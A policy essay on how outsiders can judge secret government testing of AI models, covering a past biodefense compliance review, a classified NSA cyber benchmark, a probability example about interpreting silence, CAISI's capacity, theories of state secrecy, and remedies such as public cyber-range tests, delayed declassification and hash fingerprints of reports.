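Leonard thought that such research could be justified but should be done openly, because other countries assume the worst about a secret program once they discover it. Other countries said little about the U.S. research, however. Brugger (2001), in *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, quotes a European official who worried that other countries would now find it easier to pass off their own work as biodefense. The official also expected the attacks of 11 September to soften criticism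 of the United States.

### The biodefense center and its compliance review

A former senior Clinton official conceded that someone should have been responsible for checking that the projects were useful and consistent with the treaty. In August 2005, DHS gave that job to a Compliance Review Group for its own research. By then, much of the controversy concerned the department's new National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, which studies how dangerous particular germs are and how terrorists might use them.

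A 2004 presentation on the center listed plans to grow, modify, package and disperse germs, including genetically engineered ones. DHS originally intended to classify all the work. Critics feared that other countries would copy the work, or that American scientists would invent threats that no terrorist had thought of. By 2007, most of the 35 to 50 projects a year were unclassified, and most of the money went to work on traditional agents. But DHS could still classify a result that revealed a serious vulnerability.

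The government could sometimes remedy a threat while keeping it secret. Okutani describes a threat to the water supply that the government could reduce by changing a standard, such as a temperature setting. Officials passed the finding to the Department of Agriculture, and the government revised the standard without publicizing the reason.

The Army's medical biodefense program had been much more open. It was unclassified from 1969 into the 1990s, although the intelligence behind it stayed secret and the Army could classify sensitive results. Its scientists developed a vaccine for Argentine hemorrhagic fever with Argentine researchers, and Okutani doubts that foreign governments would have accepted experimental drugs from a secret program. But the program mostly developed vaccines and did not model attacks, so it had less to keep secret. Its openness also did not stop the Soviet Union from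 expanding a secret weapons program.

The DHS review starts with a project summary and a checklist of 22 questions. They ask, for example, whether the project is meant to make a germ more harmful and whether it uses an aerosol chamber. Analysts who are independent of the researchers then sort the projects into three categories:

- **No compliance concern:** the group receives a summary of two or three paragraphs.
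- **Possible appearance of a concern:** the group receives a summary and a briefing, for example on a study of how to produce or disperse a germ.
- **Experiments or quantities that could raise questions about intent:** the project's manager and a compliance officer brief the group, and its members have to sign.

The deputy secretary chairs the group, whose other members include the department's general counsel and its head of policy. If they disagree, the secretary decides. By July 2007 the group had met four times and reviewed hundreds of projects, an average of at least 50 per meeting. That pace may be reasonable if most of the projects were harmless, but it leaves little time for the difficult ones.

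Okutani praised the amount of internal scrutiny but found that outsiders still knew little about what the center was doing, who was doing it and why. She learned many of the details by interviewing officials and a consultant. The outside scientific reviewers were not very visible either. Battelle, which ran the center, had set up an advisory council. The names of its members were not public, and they could raise concerns but had no authority to recommend changes. A newer group drawn from several agencies worked under a directive that the government had not released.

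Publishing the checklist and the number of meetings revealed nothing about any pathogen. It let outsiders see that a review took place and notice its weaknesses, such as having no members from outside the department. But these facts do not show whether the group ever rejected a project or required changes to one. Without that information, a skeptic has little reason to believe that the review is more than paperwork. An agency that tests AI models in secret could publish a yearly count of its internal reviews, including how many led to a repeated test or a changed conclusion.

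## Hidden risks or missing tests

As of early December 2026, no result from the NSA's classified cyber benchmark was public. An outsider can explain the silence in three ways:

- The testers found something serious and the government is withholding it.
- The testers did a sound job and found nothing serious.
- The testers did little testing, so the government has little to report.

Legislators would respond differently to these explanations. If the government is withholding evidence of a danger, they should ask whether the developer has fixed it. If the testers lack staff or time, declassifying their reports would not help much, and Congress would do better to increase their funding. A model that nobody tested properly may also be as dangerous as one with an alarming secret report, without officials knowing it. Both explanations can be partly true, since an agency might test a model thoroughly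 for hacking risks and hardly at all for biological ones.

### What people have made of the silence

Some critics suspect a hidden danger. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said that if companies were building harmful capabilities that governments then used, "we wouldn't know". There is some evidence that officials were worried. The White House told CAISI to stop publishing in June amid growing concern that criminals could use advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models later the same week. But general worry doesn't show that tests found a hidden danger, and the restriction became public within hours.

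The Semafor columnist who defended the framework thought "there isn't a ball to hide yet". He compared AI to the airplanes of the 1920s, which took decades of regulation and better engineering to become safe. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* partly supports him, reporting that the framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way, so the government may have added little new testing. His view is less convincing now than it was in August, when the framework was a few days old.

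Others think the secrecy protects useful knowledge about hacking. Hickok (2026) strongly criticizes the order in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, but concedes that a classified benchmark stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. DiMolfetta also relays a New York Times report that the NSA was experimenting with Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. An agency with such plans would not want to disclose which attacks a model does well.

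This last view explains the government's motive but not what the testers found. A model that is very good at breaking into networks is both dangerous and useful, so protecting cyber knowledge could mean withholding evidence of a danger. The NSA would also want to protect its benchmark if no model had ever reached the threshold.

### A worked example

To illustrate with invented numbers how much an outsider can learn from silence, suppose she initially gives a 0.2 probability to a withheld danger, 0.4 to a sound test that found nothing serious, and 0.4 to little testing. She then estimates how likely silence would be in each case, multiplies each probability by that likelihood, and divides each product by their total so that the results add up to 1.

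If the government bans all publication, silence is certain whatever happened, so her probabilities don't change.

Now suppose the agency is allowed to publish and likes to share good news. It announces 70% of sound tests that find nothing serious and stays silent about the rest. In the other two cases it always stays silent. Multiplying each case's prior probability by its probability of silence gives 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4, which add up to 0.72. Dividing each product by 0.72 gives the probability of each case after silence, about 0.28, 0.17 and 0.56.

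An auditor then confirms that extensive testing took place but is not allowed to reveal the result. Suppose the auditor would confirm this 90% of the time if the testing had been extensive, and 10% of the time, by mistake, if it had not.

| What the outsider knows | Danger withheld | Sound test, nothing serious | Little testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Silence under a blanket ban | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
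| Silence under a blanket ban, and the auditor's confirmation | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| Silence when the agency usually announces good news | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.56 |
| The same silence, and the auditor's confirmation | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

The auditor has nearly ruled out missing tests. But the audit leaves the odds of danger to safety at 5 to 3, because the auditor would have said the same thing in either case. The outsider's probability of a withheld danger doubles only because a lack of testing is now an unlikely explanation for the silence. Process facts, such as dates and staff hours, can therefore reveal missing tests but not whether a model is dangerous.

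The table also shows that an outsider has to know the publication policy before she can infer anything from silence. If the results of the same audit go unpublished, her best guess should be that the model is safe under a blanket ban and dangerous without one. CAISI's instructions since June have been close to a ban for American models, so she can learn very little from its silence about any one of them. The decision to impose a ban might be more informative, if officials made it because they expected bad news.

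Real agencies will behave less predictably than this one. An agency that has barely tested a model can truthfully announce that its tests found no serious problems. If it did so half the time, there would be a 42% chance that a reassuring announcement rested on little testing. The government may also visibly act on a serious finding. If officials restricted or delayed a dangerous model in half of all cases, then under a blanket ban, silence without any such action would lower the probability of a withheld danger from 0.20 to 0.11. The June restrictions give some reason to expect visible action, though nobody outside government knows how often it would follow a serious finding.

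### Signs of how much testing takes place

Outsiders can check the invented figure for little testing against some real evidence, mostly about CAISI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the unit's funding this year at about $15 million, which combines its regular $10 million with half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. By that count, UK AISI has almost six times as much money, and it has more than three times the staff.

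An agency with a small budget can still run tests that already exist. When UK AISI recently had a model attack its hardest practice network, a typical run cost between $168 and $429. Building the network and paying people who can interpret the results cost much more. If CAISI is short of money, it will probably fall behind in designing new tests before it has to stop running old ones.

CAISI counted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or roughly two a month since its first agreements with developers in 2024. But NIST did not define an evaluation, so an afternoon of test questions and a month of attempted attacks might each count as one. The total may also include tests run after a model's release, since NIST's description of the agreements covers those as well as pre-release tests.

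CAISI also gets help from a task force of government testers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* describes the group, which included ten national laboratories when it began in 2024 and more than 10 agencies by May 2026. CAISI's own staff numbers therefore understate the available expertise, although membership alone does not show how many hours an agency contributes.

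According to Transformer, OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable both list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have looked less hard, or it may have reported its findings privately. Transformer also says that CAISI has some of the strongest technical talent in Washington and seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June restrictions. It says the problem was that few officials listened.

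CAISI's priorities and leadership are also in doubt. A March presentation by NIST (2026) gave the unit five focus areas, including the adoption of American AI and competition with China, but did not list testing for dangerous abilities as a separate area. Slides are weak evidence of the unit's priorities. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of the unit's senior officials would soon work for White House offices. The moves might give the unit more influence, but they might also leave fewer experienced people to run tests.

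Much less is known about the NSA. *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the NSA's web page for what was until recently the AI Security Center, gives no staff numbers, budget or count of tests. None of the three aims it lists is to measure how well a commercial model can hack. Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* cites press reports that the center works with CAISI on evaluations and supplies experts for a study of how to use commercial models on highly classified systems. The same specialists may have to do both jobs. Horizon considers the NSA's cyber talent among the deepest in government, so the center seems more likely to lack time than skill.

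The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August that the agency wanted "access to all the models". DiMolfetta points out that access could mean testing a model or just using it, through the company's service or on a government system. Kosiba's remarks didn't establish that the program for testing models before release was fully operating. The White House had told developers that the program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, so silence about those models probably means nobody tested them under the program.

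The NSA's partners have fewer resources. Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration had cut CISA's staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials. In April, the NSA and CAISI had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview but CISA did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Without access to the model, CISA could not check the other agencies' conclusions about it.

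The order sets no minimum period of access, and the government has not published how long it had access to any model. Outsiders can't list the models it tested, because developers don't have to say whether they took part, according to CBS News. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a company that refused to take part from one that took part and said nothing. Sam Altman chose to say that OpenAI had submitted Astra, and called the process "productive". Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release, Forlini reports.

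Breaking Defense (2026) notes that a developer can't opt out of the benchmark. The NSA can therefore judge a model even if its developer refuses to help, but it might have to test the public version with its safeguards on.

This evidence makes it hard to believe that the government does no testing, but it is quite plausible that the testing is limited, particularly for abilities other than hacking. There is too little evidence about the NSA's benchmark to move the estimate far from the invented 0.4.

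### Secrets whose existence is known

The law professor David Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, calls a government secret "deep" when a small group of similar officials conceals even its existence. A secret is "shallow" when the public knows that the government is withholding a particular piece of information. Most secrets fall somewhere between, depending on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they find out.

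The NSA's benchmark is a fairly shallow secret, because a public order created it. A test of a particular model may be a much deeper secret if neither the developer nor the agency has mentioned it, and legislators can't ask for a report they don't know exists. Publishing facts about the process, such as that the NSA had a model for nine days in March, would make the secret shallower and let legislators ask to see the report, without revealing what the testers found.

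Pozen's own remedies are similar. According to National Security Archive's *What is deep secrecy* (2010), he recommends disclosing the general existence of secret activities and, where possible, having other agencies and branches of government oversee them. He sees a "vast space between total public exposure and maximal internal stealth". But Jenny-Brooke Condon, also a law professor, argues that scholars have paid too little attention to shallow secrets that conceal illegal conduct. Disclosing that a test took place doesn't guarantee that anyone will be able to check it.

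Citizens need information to hold officials to account, but some policies work only if they are secret. In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argues that officials may keep a policy secret if the decision to do so is itself open to public debate. People can discuss whether the government should withhold the hacking scores of unreleased models, for how long, and who should review the decision, without knowing any of the scores.

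Order 14409 partly meets this standard because anyone can read that the benchmark is classified and debate that decision, but the unpublished framework does not, because the public can't debate rules it hasn't seen. The law review article *Secret Law* (2018) proposes that courts presume against secret law unless Congress has clearly authorized it, which would force legislators to discuss the matter. The government could reply that a voluntary framework is not law, and a court might well agree.

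Debating the rules in general terms also won't show whether officials follow them. Rahul Sagar argues in *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy* that elections can work as oversight only if citizens have a right to the information they need to judge officials. Voters who approved of a rule that "serious findings go to Congress" would still have to take someone's word that the findings had gone there.

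### What each remedy could reveal

Several reforms would give outsiders more to go on, but few would help with every explanation for silence.

| Remedy | Would it expose missing tests? | Would it expose a withheld danger? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing process facts | Yes | No | Long hours can still produce a bad test |
| Cleared outside reviewers | Yes, and poor tests too | To cleared readers | The agency controls their access |
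| Parallel public tests | Only indirectly | Yes, for the abilities they cover | Testers need the model |
| Delayed release | Yes, but late | Yes, but late | The developer has already released the model |
| A fingerprint of each report | No | No, but it exposes later changes | A bad report gets one too |

Disclosing facts about the testing process is the easiest remedy, because agencies already need most of these facts to manage their work. The rules could require an agency to register each test before it begins, as medical researchers do with drug trials. The purpose would be to keep the agency from hiding an unfinished test, the way the Atomic Energy Commission hid its reactor study. The agency could register an unannounced model under a code number until the developer announces it.

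Outside reviewers could go further than the auditor in the worked example, who could confirm only that extensive testing took place. Besides Lincoln Laboratory, the Federation of American Scientists suggests centers run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon. The reviewers could tell Congress what the testers found and tell everyone else whether the method was sound, as the 2008 review of the bioterrorism assessment did.

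#### Parallel public tests

A separate public test can distinguish a dangerous model from a safe one because its result depends on what the model can do. On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses and no planted route for an attacker. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took over the target systems in every run they completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took about 15 hours and GPT-6 Astra about 43.

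Given these results, the secret American review of Astra probably found something serious if the NSA's test was at least as demanding as the British one. The explanation that a sound test found nothing therefore looks weak for this model. The government may be withholding a finding, or it may have tested too little to make one. This inference could be wrong, because the NSA's threshold is secret and might be higher than anything Zero Energy measures.

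UK AISI also published reasons to doubt its own result. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a router misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than intended. A selective summary could easily have omitted the router error. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, meanwhile, advised organizations to deal with vulnerabilities within hours rather than days.

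In the worked example, suppose a public test finds a serious ability 80% of the time if the government is withholding a danger, 10% of the time if a sound secret test found nothing, and a third of the time if little secret testing took place. A positive result then raises the probability of a withheld danger from 0.55, its value after the audit, to 0.86, and a negative result lowers it to 0.23. The audit could not change the relative probability of danger and safety.

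Public tests can't cover everything. Nobody should publish a detailed test of whether a model can design a nuclear weapon, and outside testers may have to wait for the public version of a model. Public tests work best for hacking, where a practice network doesn't have to contain secrets.

#### Delayed release

Officials could use an existing rule to publish most results a year after a model's release. Executive Order 13526 requires them to choose a date or event for declassification when they classify something, and for an AI test they could choose the first anniversary of the release. They could still withhold nuclear weapons information and anything else that would help an attacker.

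Models improve so quickly that a year-old score would probably be of little use to attackers. Less than eight months after UK AISI reported that a model had finished its weakly defended network for the first time, two models were beating a much harder network in every completed run.

The results would come too late to influence that model's release, but they would still show how good the testers are. If the NSA had cleared 12 models and criminals had used three of them for attacks that the benchmark should have predicted, Congress would have good reason to distrust the thirteenth clearance. Testers who knew that experts would read their work in a year might also take more care over it. Officials might extend the delay whenever a result was embarrassing, so someone outside the agency should have to approve each extension.

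### A fingerprint for each report

A year is also long enough for someone to rewrite a report. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, describes critics' fears that closer White House control could lead officials to alter or mute CAISI's findings. There is no public evidence that this has happened. An agency could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of a report now, without revealing the report itself, which would let people check later whether it had been changed.

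The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short code. One common function, SHA-256, produces 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same code, but changing one comma gives a completely different code. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same code. An agency could use it as follows:

1. The testers finish the report and save it as a file.
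2. They add a long random number to the file and keep it secret with the report.
3. They run the file through the hash function.
4. The agency publishes the code and the date somewhere it can't quietly change later, such as the Federal Register.
5. When a committee, an inspector general or the public eventually receives the file, anyone who has it can run the same function and compare the codes.

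If the codes match, the report is the one the agency had on the earlier date. If they don't, somebody has changed it, but the codes don't show who or whether the change mattered. Even saving the file in a different format would change the code, so the agency has to keep the original file unchanged.

The random number prevents outsiders from guessing the report's contents. Suppose the report were a standard form with only two possible results, 30 possible dates and 20 possible scores. An outsider could write all 1,200 versions, run them all through the function in less than a second and see which one matched. With a long enough random number in the file, there are too many versions to try.

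Redaction is a bigger problem, because removing a paragraph also changes the code. The agency can solve this by making a separate code for each paragraph, each with its own random number, then running the list of codes through the function to produce one overall code, which it publishes. To withhold paragraph 4 later, it releases only the code for that paragraph, along with the other paragraphs and their random numbers. Without seeing the text of paragraph 4, readers can recompute the overall code to confirm that the released paragraphs are original and that paragraph 4 existed when the agency published the code.

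An agency could prepare two reports, one alarming and one reassuring, publish a digital fingerprint of each, and later produce whichever it preferred. To prevent this, it should number the fingerprints and link each one to a single registered test, with an inspector general checking the list. It should also publish a fingerprint of the raw test logs, because officials could soften the written report before fingerprinting it.

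The main objection is that a fingerprint can prove that a report hasn't been altered, but it can't show that the test was sound. If the NSA tested a model for two days with the wrong tools and concluded that it was harmless, the report would still get a valid fingerprint. The report would also need reviewers who can judge the test, and they could use the fingerprint to confirm, even years later, that they were reading what the testers originally wrote.
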